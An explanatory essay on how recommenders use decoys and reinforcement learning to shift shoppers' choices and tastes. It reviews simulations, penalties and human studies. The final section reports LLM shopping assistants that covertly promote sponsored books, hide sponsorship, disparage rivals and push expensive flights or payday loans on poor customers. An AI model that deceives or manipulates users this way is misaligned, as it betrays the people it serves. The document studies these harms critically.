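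Decision forests are more flexible. Each tree represents a type of customer, whose purchase is determined by a series of yes-or-no questions about which products are on the page. For example, one type might buy the second product if the decoy is there and the first product otherwise. The strong decoy's figures fit a forest in which 7% of visitors are of this type, 33% always buy the first product, 30% always buy the second and 20% never buy. The remaining 10% buy the third product when it is available. When it is removed, 5% of all visitors switch from it to the second product, 1% switch to the decoy and 4% buy nothing.

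The 7% could be smaller, but the forest must contain a similar tree. Even if every buyer of the third product had switched to the second, the second would have reached only 40%. It reached 42%, so at least 2% of visitors bought the second product but would have chosen the first product or nothing from the original slate. Visitors whose values for the products were fixed could not have changed their choices this way.

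A forest with enough trees and enough splits in each tree can reproduce any pattern of choices, including accidents in the data. A program that searches millions of slates for the highest predicted profit will tend to find those whose profit the model overestimates most, so some of the decoys it picks will be errors. Neural models like those of Pfannschmidt and colleagues have the same problem, and it is harder to tell which interactions they have learned. Pfannschmidt and colleagues built new test problems partly because it was difficult to establish whether standard ranking datasets contained any context effects.

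### Simulated users and their favourites

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, tested the whole sequence from logs to trained recommender to clicks, but with simulated users. Before using any recommender, they showed each simulated user every item by itself, which no shop can do with real customers, and recorded the probability of a click. They treated these probabilities as the user's initial preferences and the highest-scoring items as the user's favourites. They then trained recommenders on simulated clicks, used them to recommend items to the same users, and measured the click rate and the share of clicks that went to favourites. They call it manipulation when the click rate rises and the favourites' share falls.

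Zhu and colleagues' simplest users choose among three forms of transport according to the regret model described earlier. They always notice the top option, but notice the second 80% of the time and the third 60%. They slightly prefer the fast, expensive option (the competitor in the earlier example) to the slow, cheap one (the target). By the formula Zhu and colleagues use for items shown alone, users click the competitor 52.5% of the time and the target 50%.

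| Third option | Position of the favourite | Click rate | Favourite's share of clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy for the target | Top | 25.6% | 50% |
| Decoy for the target | Bottom | 26.4% | 24% |
| Middling option, not a decoy | Top | 26.6% | 45% |
| Middling option, not a decoy | Bottom | 26.6% | 21% |

Moving the favourite from the top to the bottom halves its share with or without a decoy, so the fall is due to position. The decoy accounts for the small rise in the click rate, from 25.6% to 26.4%. Under the regret model, someone who notices only the target and the decoy has an easy decision and clicks something 82% of the time, compared with 74% for someone who notices only the target and the favourite.

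Zhu and colleagues generated training data with two hand-written rankings, one that put the target and decoy at the top and one that put the favourite there, and mixed the results in different proportions. They trained two models on each mixture: DeepFM, the single-item baseline, which scores each option independently, and SetRank, which scores the options jointly. When all the data came from the decoy-first ranking, SetRank drew more clicks than DeepFM, and a smaller share of them went to favourites. As the proportion of decoy-first data rose, DeepFM changed gradually, while SetRank changed abruptly between 40% and 80%.

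DeepFM presumably changed because the target held the top position in the decoy-first logs and got the clicks that come with it. SetRank can go further because it can put the target first only when a decoy is present. These results are good evidence that a re-ranker can copy a decoy pattern from its training data, but weaker evidence that it would discover one, because the experimenters planted the pattern. Both models could only reorder a fixed set of three options, so neither could add a decoy to the page.

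The next simulation used a click model trained on records of real web searches. Zhu and colleagues took 35,000 queries with ten documents each, drew five at random for each page, and had the recommender order them. The simulated user reads from top to bottom, and each document can affect the chance of a click on those below it. Half of the recommender's training data came from ranking documents by initial preference, and half came from a program that tried every order and picked the one with the most expected clicks.

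| Ranking | Click rate | Favourites' share of clicks | Manipulation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By initial preference | 0.1961 | 0.8383 | 1.00 |
| DeepFM | 0.2010 | 0.7467 | 1.12 |
| LambdaFM | 0.2012 | 0.7188 | 1.15 |
| SetRank | 0.2031 | 0.7293 | 1.14 |
| Best order for clicks | 0.2323 | 0.5500 | 1.38 |

The order of the documents matters to these users. The best order gets 18% more clicks than ranking by initial preference, and far fewer of those clicks go to favourites. But SetRank achieves only about a fifth of that gain. It gets 1% more clicks than DeepFM and lowers the favourites' share by another 1.7 percentage points. DeepFM had already lowered that share by 9.2 points without representing any interaction between documents. Most of the fall in the favourites' share therefore comes from the training data and from ordinary errors in estimating what users like, and joint scoring adds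 a little more.

Some of the fall in the favourites' share of clicks could be harmless, since a user who clicks all her favourites and then something else has a lower share but has lost nothing. Multiplying the averages gives a rough check. For every 100 documents shown, favourites receive about 16.4 clicks under ranking by initial preference and 14.8 under SetRank, while other documents receive about 3.2 and 5.5. So under SetRank users click more in total but click fewer of their favourites.

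The manipulation score in the table combines both changes:

score = exp( max(0, (F₀ − F)/(F₀ + F)) + max(0, (C − C₀)/(C₀ + C)) )

where F is the favourites' share, C is the click rate, and F₀ and C₀ are their values when the same documents are ranked by initial preference. A score of 1 means that the ranking neither reduced the favourites' share nor raised the click rate. Because the formula adds the two terms, a ranking can score badly by showing people things they like less, even if it gains almost nothing. That happened with LambdaFM, which also scores documents one at a time but learns from pairs of them. It has the highest score of the three trained models, although it can't represent a decoy. Zhu and colleagues comment that not every departure from users' preferences is effective manipulation, which is fair, but it also means that their main measure doesn't isolate the use of decoys.

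Their case study has a similar problem. After training on data from the click-maximising program alone, SetRank put both the user's favourite document and her least favourite at an average position of 3.00 out of 5. DeepFM put them at 2.56 and 3.47 respectively. Zhu and colleagues conclude that SetRank manipulates more. But a random shuffle would also give an average of 3.00 for both, so we can't tell from the averages whether the ordering was clever or unrelated to her preferences. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the click-maximising program better with a single user, for whom showing a middling document before her favourite gives the two a combined score of 2.26, compared with 1.96 when the favourite comes first. They liken this to the decoy effect, but it is a contrast between a good document and a less good one, and search results have no prices, so no document here is a decoy in the sense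 of the beer or flight examples.

### Simulations with repeated recommendations

Zhu and colleagues also simulated users who return for several rounds and whose preferences change with what they see. In one simulation, 100 documents belong to ten topics, and the recommender shows one document per round for up to 20 rounds. Each user has a limited amount of time, and high-quality documents use up less of it. A planning program given the average quality of each topic can give up clicks early on to move the user towards topics that will keep her longer. In the first nine rounds, it drew fewer clicks than ranking by the user's initial preferences, but it drew more from the tenth onwards.

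One trained model ignored what the user had clicked during the session. It had a click rate of 0.3725, and 53% of clicks went to favourites. A second model took those clicks into account and had a click rate of 0.3827, with only 32% of clicks going to favourites. By the paper's definition, the second model is more manipulative. But in this simulation, the way to earn more clicks is to move people towards better documents, which many users would regard as the purpose of a recommender. A lower share of clicks on favourites could mean either that a user's taste improved or that the system exploited the user.

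The last simulation used a model of players' behaviour trained on logs from NetEase, a Chinese games company. All the training data for this simulation came from a program that used reinforcement learning to maximise clicks. "Static" models used only the user's history before the session, while "dynamic" ones also used what she had just clicked. Preference shift measures how much the user's ranked list of favourites changed, from 0 for identical lists to 1 for completely different ones.

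| Ranking | Click rate | Favourites' share of clicks | Preference shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| By initial preference | 0.4375 | 0.9998 | 0.650 |
| GRU, static | 0.4643 | 0.6967 | 0.758 |
| GRU, dynamic | 0.4855 | 0.6373 | 0.766 |
| BERT4Rec, static | 0.4574 | 0.6947 | 0.756 |
| BERT4Rec, dynamic | 0.4947 | 0.6106 | 0.769 |
| Click-maximising program | 0.5515 | 0.5678 | 0.774 |

The dynamic models drew more clicks, fewer of which went to favourites, and a third pair of models showed the same pattern. The models differed much less in preference shift. Even a recommender that shows people only what they already like produces a shift of 0.65, and using recent clicks adds about 0.01. The simulated player's click history is part of her description, so almost anything she clicks changes what the model predicts she will like. When little of the training data came from the click-maximising program,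 the static models were more manipulative.

The journal version, *Understanding or Manipulation* (2024), has the same figures for the search simulation as the preprint, but adds BERT4Rec and doubles the number of transport examples. Its abstract slightly weakens the preprint's claim that a high click rate does not mean a better understanding of preferences, saying instead that it "does not necessarily mean" this. Both versions conclude that real users can be manipulated, which goes beyond the evidence, because real people only supplied old logs and never saw the recommenders' slates. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure requires the ranking model's raw output and the complete set of documents, so individual users can't apply it to the shops they use.

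### Programs that steer people in the laboratory

Experiments with real participants show that a program can learn to steer human choices, though in games much simpler than shopping. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to imitate how people play. They then trained a second program to steer that network, and tested the program on new people. In one game, participants chose repeatedly between two options that sometimes gave a reward. The program had to assign the same number of rewards to each option, so it could influence people only through the timing of the rewards. Participants still chose the option it was steering them toward roughly 70% of the time.

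*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) launched a competition that set human designers a similar task. The aim was to find out whether designers could influence people more efficiently with quantitative models of choice than with the rules of thumb that psychologists usually offer. The organisers recruited 3,521 people online, and each person made 100 choices between two sides, with 25 rewards hidden on each side. One entry, described in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, rewarded the favoured side in a regular sequence, with gaps that grew from one choice to four. It gave no rewards on the other side at first, and it suspended the sequence when a participant chose that side.

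That entry's designers wrote the rule, so the entry doesn't show what a program would learn unaided. Dezfouli and colleagues' experiment does show this, and its method would transfer naturally to shopping. A company could train a model of its customers on logs and then train a recommender against that model, much as Zhu and colleagues trained their click-maximising program against simulated players. But the laboratory program assigned the rewards itself, and its subjects made dozens of quick choices with little at stake. A shop sees far fewer decisions from each customer and can't control how much they enjoy what they buy.

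### What might stop a seller

A shop that depends on repeat customers has a reason not to push them into purchases they regret. Theocharous and colleagues also describe recommendation fatigue, in which people start ignoring offers that appear too often. A system trained on long-term value could therefore learn to avoid decoys that a system trained on single visits would use. In the invented example, the strong decoy earns an extra $1.70 per visitor, and an ordinary visit is worth $14.50. The decoy loses money overall if it prevents more than about one future visit for every eight or nine visitors.

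That would be a heavy loss for something most customers wouldn't notice. Someone who buys the second product because of a decoy may be happy with it, and she can't know that she would have bought the first product from a different page. A retention target discourages bad products and unpleasant surprises much more reliably than it discourages decoys. Long-term targets don't rule out steering either. Theocharous and colleagues illustrate such targets with a car company that gets more clicks and purchases per customer by showing a finance offer and a service deal before the discount. They also argue that the next generation of recommenders needs to incorporate human cognitive biases.

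Reputation is a stronger check on practices that outsiders can document, as volunteers did with Instacart's price tests. If everyone sees the same decoy, there are no differing screenshots to publish, and the shop can plausibly say it didn't plan the decoy. Sellers have more reason to worry about the laboratory finding that decoys reduced demand in personalised lists, because that loss didn't depend on anyone exposing the practice. A system trained on sales should also learn to stop showing decoys where they reduce demand.

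Competition works best against high prices. If a shop charges $951 for a flight that another sells for $900, travellers who compare will leave. But a decoy can shift buyers to a more profitable product whose price is the same everywhere, and a rival can't win them back by undercutting. A rival could offer clearer pages, though customers would have to notice and care. Competition can even spread the use of decoys. A shop that earns $16.20 per visitor with decoys can outbid one that earns $14.50 without them for the same advertising space, so the shop without decoys may get fewer visitors.

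These pressures raise the effect size a decoy needs to be profitable, but they don't make decoys unprofitable in general. The field evidence suggests that many real decoys have small effects. A re-ranker trained on profit would most plausibly learn to use decoys in shops like the online jeweller, where products have a few comparable attributes, margins differ widely and the shop controls its prices.

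### Exploiting an effect and intending to

A re-ranker can show the strong decoy without having a concept of a decoy or aiming to mislead anyone. It predicts a profit of $16.20 for one slate and $14.50 for another, and the program displays the slate with the higher predicted profit. Zhu and colleagues deliberately leave intent out of their definition of manipulation, arguing that the harm is the same whatever the motive. Under their definition, a recommender manipulates a user if her preferences change during the interaction and the change raises the platform's revenue. This makes manipulation easier to measure, but the definition is very broad. It also covers a bookshop that introduces a reader to a novelist she comes to love and then sells her the novelist's other books.

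A narrower test is to check why the system chose a particular slate. In the invented example, the decoy sells to 1% of visitors and earns $0.30, while the previous product in that slot earned $1.50. The decoy's own sales can't justify its place, so the system must be showing it for its effect on sales of the other two products. An engineer with access to the re-ranker can check this by replacing the decoy with a neutral product and measuring how far the target's predicted sales fall. If they fall a long way, the system is exploiting the decoy effect, whether or not anyone intended it to.

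Whether a decoy is intentional depends on the people who build and run the system. An engineer who trains a re-ranker on profit and never examines the product lists it produces hasn't set out to use decoys, though she may be careless. If she checks the lists, sees that a product is there only to make its neighbour look better, and leaves it in place, the company is using the decoy on purpose.

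## Whether repeated recommendation changes what people want

A successful decoy changes one purchase, but a recommender that serves the same customer for years could gain much more by changing her tastes, because that would affect every later purchase.

Suppose an online grocer recommends one tea on each visit. Ordinary tea earns $2 a visit. Fine tea earns an average of $1 at first because the customer seldom buys it, but each time she sees it, she has a 10% chance of developing a lasting preference for it, after which every visit earns $4. Over five visits, recommending fine tea every time earns about $7.70, compared with $10 for ordinary tea. Over 20 visits, it earns about $54, compared with $40. A system trained to maximize revenue per visit would keep recommending ordinary tea, while one trained to maximize revenue per customer over 20 visits would recommend fine tea.

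A recommender can also gain if people become easier to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that a site may have more to offer for some tastes than for others, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones.

### A user who changes with what she sees

Carroll and colleagues describe the user by a state, meaning everything about her that affects her future behaviour, including her tastes. In each period the recommender shows a slate, she picks an item, and her state changes in a way that depends on the slate. A far-sighted recommender chooses slates to maximise

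r(u₁, s₁) + γ r(u₂, s₂) + γ² r(u₃, s₃) + …

where uₜ is her state in period t, sₜ is the slate, r is the reward (such as a click or a profit), and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Today's slate affects u₂, and u₂ affects every reward after that, so a slate can be worth showing purely for its effect on her. In the tea example γ is 1. The first recommendation of fine tea costs the grocer $1, but it has a one in ten chance of adding $2 to each of 19 later visits, which is worth $3.80. If γ is 0, the later terms vanish and the recommender is myopic: it has no reason to give up the dollar.

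Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use a causal diagram to trace the same incentive. A recommendation can raise later rewards through the clicks the system records, as its designers intend, or by changing the user's interests, which the system doesn't observe. They define user tampering as exploiting the second route. Their test is whether the system makes any recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations could not change users' interests, a comparison that can be run only in a simulation.

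In their own simulation, Kasirzadeh and Evans had a program recommend 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The program used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to maximise its total reward. They simulated five kinds of user. The "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. They also built in a rule that articles from the opposing side raise a user's chance of clicking articles from her own side, up to 75%.

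With left-wing users, the program used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify their preferences, the second quarter to show them mostly right-wing articles, and the second half to show them left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Showing the strong left user seven right-wing articles loses about two clicks, but if they push her to the 75% limit, the next 15 articles gain about five clicks. The program also used this strategy on users who were absent from its training, but not on centrists, whom it couldn't polarise.

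In this simulation, a right-wing article acts as a decoy spread over time, since few people click it and its benefit comes from what they click later. But a much simpler program, which recommended ten articles at random and then stuck with the most successful source, earned a similar total reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that Q-learning still ended up polarising people. The result is also mildly reassuring, because a company that banned the tactic would have lost little.

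The simulation by Carroll and colleagues models something closer to ordinary taste. It represents each user's preferences as a direction on a circle. Users gradually move towards tastes that they expect the site to satisfy. Those near either of two points on the circle choose less randomly, so the recommender gets more reward from serving them. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning shifted users who had started elsewhere into one narrow region. Carroll and colleagues say they designed the environment so that shifting users' preferences would increase the recommender's reward, and that this won't necessarily be true in real settings.

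### Drift under short-sighted systems

Making the recommender in that simulation myopic only partly solved the problem, because it still moved users in the same direction, though less far. Myopic systems can also acquire long-term incentives by accident. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) observes that a recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. The paper calls the incentive to make users more predictable "hidden" if the learning method doesn't respond to it, even though responding would raise the score.

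Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game that a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and adds a full point in the next round, so a program that cares only about the current round should never cooperate. Simple myopic programs didn't, but many cooperated once the researchers added population-based training, which runs several copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Copies that had cooperated by chance tended to score well, so the procedure multiplied them.

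Myopic Q-learning failed in three of five runs even without that procedure, cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so it tended to be cooperating again when the reward for its earlier cooperation arrived, and the program credited that reward to the current move instead of the earlier one.

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site where seeing an article raises a user's interest in similar ones, and users who dislike what they see visit less. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, those trained this way caused more of this change at the same level of accuracy.

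An ordinary shop can create the same incentive without this algorithm. Suppose it trains every model on single visits, but after three months keeps whichever model earned the most per customer. If one model happened to give its customers more expensive tastes, the shop will probably keep it. Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the models among groups of users so that no model benefits from the changes it causes. A shop could approximate this by assigning models by visit instead of by customer, but it would then be unable to see any long-term effects, good or bad. Context swapping worked well in the game but failed on the simulated news site.

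Drift doesn't require an incentive at all. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a person's tastes p and an item's attributes q as arrows of length 1. Her liking for the item, p·q, is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. After she consumes the item, her new taste points in the direction of

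p + η(p·q)q

where η is how impressionable she is. Things she likes pull her towards them, and things she dislikes push her away. If a site keeps recommending one item, the tangent of the angle between her taste and the item shrinks by a factor of 1 + η each time. With η at 0.1, someone who starts with a liking of 0.50 reaches 0.83 after ten recommendations and 0.97 after twenty.

Under this rule, a site can earn high ratings by repeating almost anything a user mildly likes. Its logs would look like those of a site that had correctly identified the user's taste from the start. If the site serves many people from a short list of items, each person's taste also converges on the nearest item, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse. But they also cite evidence that people get bored with similar content, and if that effect is stronger, repeating an item makes people like it less.

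### Retraining on the system's own effects

A myopic recommender can also influence its users through the data it later learns from. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of this process, starting from the real histories of 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 Last.fm listeners. For each choice, a simulated user picked from the recommender's top 20 items with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose on her own. The recommender retrained every month on these choices. The researchers ran the simulation with eight recommendation methods and adoption rates from 0 to 100%.

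The researchers measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if purchases are spread evenly over items and approaches 1 if they are concentrated on a few. Individuals' coefficients rose month after month, so each person's consumption became less varied. On Amazon, total demand usually became more concentrated as adoption of recommendations increased. Under the most extreme method, the coefficient for all purchases was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody did. Three methods more than doubled the overlap between shoppers' purchases. The changes on Last.fm were smaller.

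*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the project, concluded that the loop makes individual purchases more varied, mainly among medium and heavy buyers. The 2026 paper explains the conflict by noting that, after two years, people who follow recommendations more often can have more varied purchase histories than people who follow them less often, even though everyone's variety has been falling.

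The recommender is an unlikely cause of that fall. Barlacchi and colleagues report it at all adoption rates, and their simulations include a rate of zero, where nobody follows a recommendation. A simpler explanation is that 40% of the options a simulated shopper considers for herself come from her own most frequent past purchases, so she tends to buy the same things again. The simulated shoppers also have no tastes separate from their purchases that could change. The results for total demand are better evidence of what recommendations do, but they concern what people buy rather than what they want.

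### Penalties, budgets and their baselines

Carroll and colleagues propose penalizing a recommender for the shifts it causes in users' tastes. They score each item a user chooses by her current tastes, her initial tastes, and the tastes she would have developed under a recommender that picks at random, then add the three scores. Suppose someone has come to value fine tea at 0.9, but would have valued it at 0.2 originally and 0.3 after random recommendations. The fine tea's total is 1.4. If the recommender had left her tastes alone and she had chosen an ordinary tea that she values at 0.6 by all three measures, the total would have been 1.8, so the recommender no longer gains by shifting her tastes.

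The table gives the average scores over 1,000 simulated histories. "Far-sighted" means trained by reinforcement learning on total reward.

| Recommender | By current tastes | By initial tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

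Without the penalty, the far-sighted recommender led users to items that they valued highly at the time but would have found worthless with their original tastes. The penalty corrected this. Carroll and colleagues describe the drop in engagement as slight, but engagement fell 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, and few companies would accept that voluntarily.

A real company would also have to estimate tastes, since it can't observe them. Carroll and colleagues trained a model to do this from simulated slates and choices. When they trained recommenders against that model, the estimated total was 15.15 for the penalised recommender (true value 15.52) and 7.17 for the unpenalised one (true value 3.36). The estimates ranked the two correctly but badly understated the harm done by the unpenalised one. The method also assumes that people choose according to a logit model, so it could count a choice shift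 caused by a decoy as a change in taste. Its predictions did hold up under one incorrect choice model they tried.

Every penalty needs a baseline, and both initial tastes and random recommendations have problems as baselines. Using initial tastes penalises changes that customers make on their own. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who develops an interest in politics by herself and keeps getting recommendations based on an outdated model of her. Random recommendations allow for natural change, but they still depend on the catalogue. If a grocer stocks 90 fine teas and ten ordinary ones, random selection will mostly recommend fine tea.

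A path-specific objective removes the incentive to change customers' tastes rather than penalizing the change. Kasirzadeh and Evans credit Farquhar and colleagues (2022) with this approach, which uses causal reasoning to limit a program's ability to find ways to manipulate users. Training counts only rewards that arrive through permitted routes, which exclude changes in taste. In the grocer's case, it would value all later visits as if the customer had the tastes she would have had under a baseline policy, such as recommending ordinary tea. Recommending fine tea would then cost $1 and gain nothing. The company still has to choose the baseline policy and predict tastes under it.

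Tastes may still change under such an objective, because it gives the system no incentive to prevent change. Krueger and colleagues often consider this preferable, since people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. Carroll and colleagues are more worried about the remaining influence, because systems with no incentive to shift users' tastes can still influence them in systematically undesirable ways.

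An influence budget would cap switching, for example at two customers in 100 beyond the number who would switch to fine tea under the baseline. A penalty may not prevent a shift that is very profitable. A charge of $10 for each customer who switches lowers the expected gain from the first recommendation of fine tea from $3.80 to $2.80, which still exceeds its $1 cost. A charge of $30 lowers the gain to $0.80, which is less than the cost, so the company would stop making the recommendation. A budget would apply however profitable the switches were, but the company would need to count them accurately and would have some freedom to choose a convenient baseline.

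Dean and Morgenstern show that varied recommendations can hold tastes steady in their model. If two teas lie 30° to either side of a customer's taste, recommending one or the other at random with equal odds pulls her equally in both directions on average. Always recommending the single closest item slowly pulls her taste towards it. Their guarantee assumes that the catalogue is varied enough, that the customer becomes less impressionable over time, and that the recommender knows her initial taste, which is again the baseline.

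Users could also protect their opinions by clicking less. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model people who do this once their opinions have moved too far from where they started. A user's next opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion, her friends' current opinions and, if she clicks, the recommended content. As an illustration, her own current opinion can replace her friends' opinions, with weights of 0.5 on her original opinion, 0.3 on her current one and 0.2 on the content. If her original opinion is 0 and the content is always at 1, her opinion settles at about 0.29 while she keeps clicking and falls to 0.04 two periods after she stops.

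That user's preferences have not changed permanently, but in Dean and Morgenstern's model nothing returns her tastes to where they started, so any shift the site causes lasts. The two models imply very different harms from the same recommender, and only studies of people can show which is more accurate.

### Evidence from people

The incentives, drift and remedies described so far come from mathematics and simulated users. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders influence preferences in undesirable ways in practice. In 2026 Barlacchi and colleagues wrote that experiments on real platforms are limited by short observation periods and restricted access to company data, and often produce conflicting findings. They cite Lee and Hosanagar (2018) as finding that recommendations can broaden what each person explores while concentrating total demand.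 Wang and colleagues (2024) found that recommendations steered people towards more similar items, and Holtz and colleagues (2020) found that recommendations made listening less diverse over time. Guess and colleagues (2023) found no short-term filter-bubble effect on political attitudes.

Going by the summaries in Barlacchi and colleagues, none of these studies establishes that a recommender gave shoppers a lasting taste for different or more expensive products. Changes in the variety of what people buy or play have several possible causes. A grocer could recommend fine tea to a random half of its customers for six months, then stop. If that half kept buying more fine tea than the other half, any of the explanations below might be correct.

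| Explanation | What should close the gap between the groups |
|---|---|
| Narrower exposure: cheaper teas remain far down their pages | Showing both groups every tea in the same neutral order |
| Habit: they reorder the last tea without looking | Removing the reorder button so that everyone chooses afresh |
| Learning: they found out that they like fine tea | Giving the other half free samples |
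| Changed taste: exposure itself made them want it more | None of these |

Only the last of the four clearly means that the recommender changed what people want, although learning also counts as a lasting preference change. A raised reference price could temporarily produce the same pattern.

Psychologists have better evidence that choosing something can change how much a person wants it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which people who chose between options then valued the chosen one more and the rejected one less. Later research found this effect mostly where the original preference was weak or uncertain. Some of the apparent change may not be real, since a person who rates two kettles equally and then picks one may have liked it slightly better all along. The research also concerns choices in general, not purchases that a recommender prompted.

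If the effect carries over to shopping, a recommender could change buyers' tastes even if it was trained only to make the immediate sale. Decoys work mainly on buyers who are nearly indifferent between the options, and these buyers' preferences are also the most likely to follow their choices. A shopper who buys the more expensive kettle because of a decoy might prefer that brand next time.

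## Shopping assistants built on language models

The recommenders described so far have a limited set of ways to frame products. They choose which products to show together, in what order, and beside which label or price. An assistant built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text, also writes the product descriptions. If a shopper asks for a kettle, the assistant searches the catalogue, picks a few, describes them and answers her questions. It might tell her that the $60 kettle should last for years and that some buyers find the $40 one noisy. A shopper who asks about design may read different reasons for buying the same $60 kettle.

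A shopping assistant frames products for each shopper individually and can change the framing when she objects. This makes the framing harder for outsiders to check. Volunteers detected Instacart's price tests by comparing screenshots of the same basket, but two people who compare their conversations with an assistant expect them to differ.

### Selling books in conversation

In January and February 2026, researchers at Princeton University ran two preregistered experiments in which they asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495, priced between $2.99 and $10. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books each person saw as "sponsored", and only one group knew about the sponsorship. People used either a search engine or an assistant running on one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, or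 the Chinese models Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2.

| Group | Treatment of sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|---|
| Search, placement | Top two positions on each page of ten | 22.4% |
| Chat, placement | First in the row of books the assistant shows | 26.8% |
| Chat, persuasion | The assistant has instructions to promote them | 61.2% |
| Chat, persuasion with labels | The same, plus a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
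| Chat, concealed persuasion | Instructions to promote them and hide the intent | 40.7% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so placement at the top of the page had very little effect. Moving from search to chat raised the share of people choosing sponsored books by about four percentage points, and telling the assistant to promote the books raised it by another 34. The five models did not differ significantly.

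The rate was 5.7 points lower with labels, a difference chance could easily produce. The groups with labels and with concealed persuasion took part about three weeks after the others, so these comparisons also depend on the two sets of readers being alike. Still, more than half of the people who had read a warning and could see the labels chose a sponsored book. A label identifies the sponsored product but not which sentences of the assistant's advice are there to sell it.

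Few people noticed the promotion. In the persuasion group, 22.3% reported any bias, and 17.9% detected it correctly by the researchers' stricter measure. Labels raised the second figure to 35.1%, and concealment lowered it to 9.5%. Assistants that hid their intent sold fewer sponsored books than those that promoted openly, but far more than placement did.

To find out how the assistants had done it, the researchers coded the description of every book. The assistants used superlatives or emotional language for nearly all sponsored books and hardly any others. They were also much more likely to tie a sponsored book to the reader's own tastes (a gap of 65 percentage points) and to add flattering claims that nobody could verify from the catalogue (43 points). Outright false claims were rare, with a gap of 3 points. Other books more often got caveats and warnings (by 55 points) and flat, perfunctory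 descriptions (by 42 points).

Buyers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant hedged about the other books or barely described them. Superlatives had no detectable association with that choice. The models decided when to hedge, so this is a correlation. If it reflects a real effect, it resembles that of a decoy, an inferior product that a shop adds to make the one next to it look better. The assistant could produce this effect without adding a product, by making a good rival sound inferior.

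Afterwards, the researchers offered everyone a dollar in place of the book. People in all five groups kept their books at about the same rate. After the researchers explained that the study was about manipulation by AI, that rate fell by about five percentage points among people who had used a persuasive assistant, but not among those who had used search. The researchers infer that the assistants had genuinely convinced people. But the average book cost $7.40, and someone who valued theirs at only $3 would still have kept it, so the offer could detect only severe regret. The sponsored books were also chosen at random, were no worse on average than the rest, and nobody paid for them. The experiments are strong evidence that an assistant can change which book people pick, but much weaker evidence about whether the change hurts them.

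### Conflicts of interest

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models the role of a travel-booking assistant and suggested, but did not require, that they favour airlines that pay the site a commission. Each model chose between two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

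On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to customers whose messages suggested a privileged background and 49% of the time to those who seemed disadvantaged. This gap widened when models reasoned before answering, mainly because they recommended the sponsored flight more often to privileged customers. Some models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight even to customers who had only enough money for the cheaper ticket. The average rate for these customers was 21%.

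Wu and colleagues also varied the commission, which had a much less consistent effect than the customer's wealth. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated this part of the experiment with GPT-3.5 and 1,200 trials. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate of sponsored recommendations by about 80 percentage points, while raising the commission from 1% to 20% never changed it by more than seven. Among the poorest customers, the rate was 15% at the lowest commission and 10% at the highest.

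The models treated a 1% commission like a 20% one, which a system trained on profit would be unlikely to do. They seem to have been following a suggestion, tempered by a rough sense of what the customer could afford, rather than working out what would earn the site most. They often followed it even when the sponsors were payday lenders. GPT-5.1 recommended one to a relevant customer 71% of the time, and in Maier and colleagues' version, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted payday loans to a person in financial distress in all 200 trials.

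In another experiment by Wu and colleagues, the customer had already picked an airline that wasn't a sponsor, but most models usually mentioned the sponsored flight anyway. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about either flight. When the models mentioned the sponsored flight, however, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and left out the flight's price 21% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the other, but nearly always failed to disclose the sponsorship.

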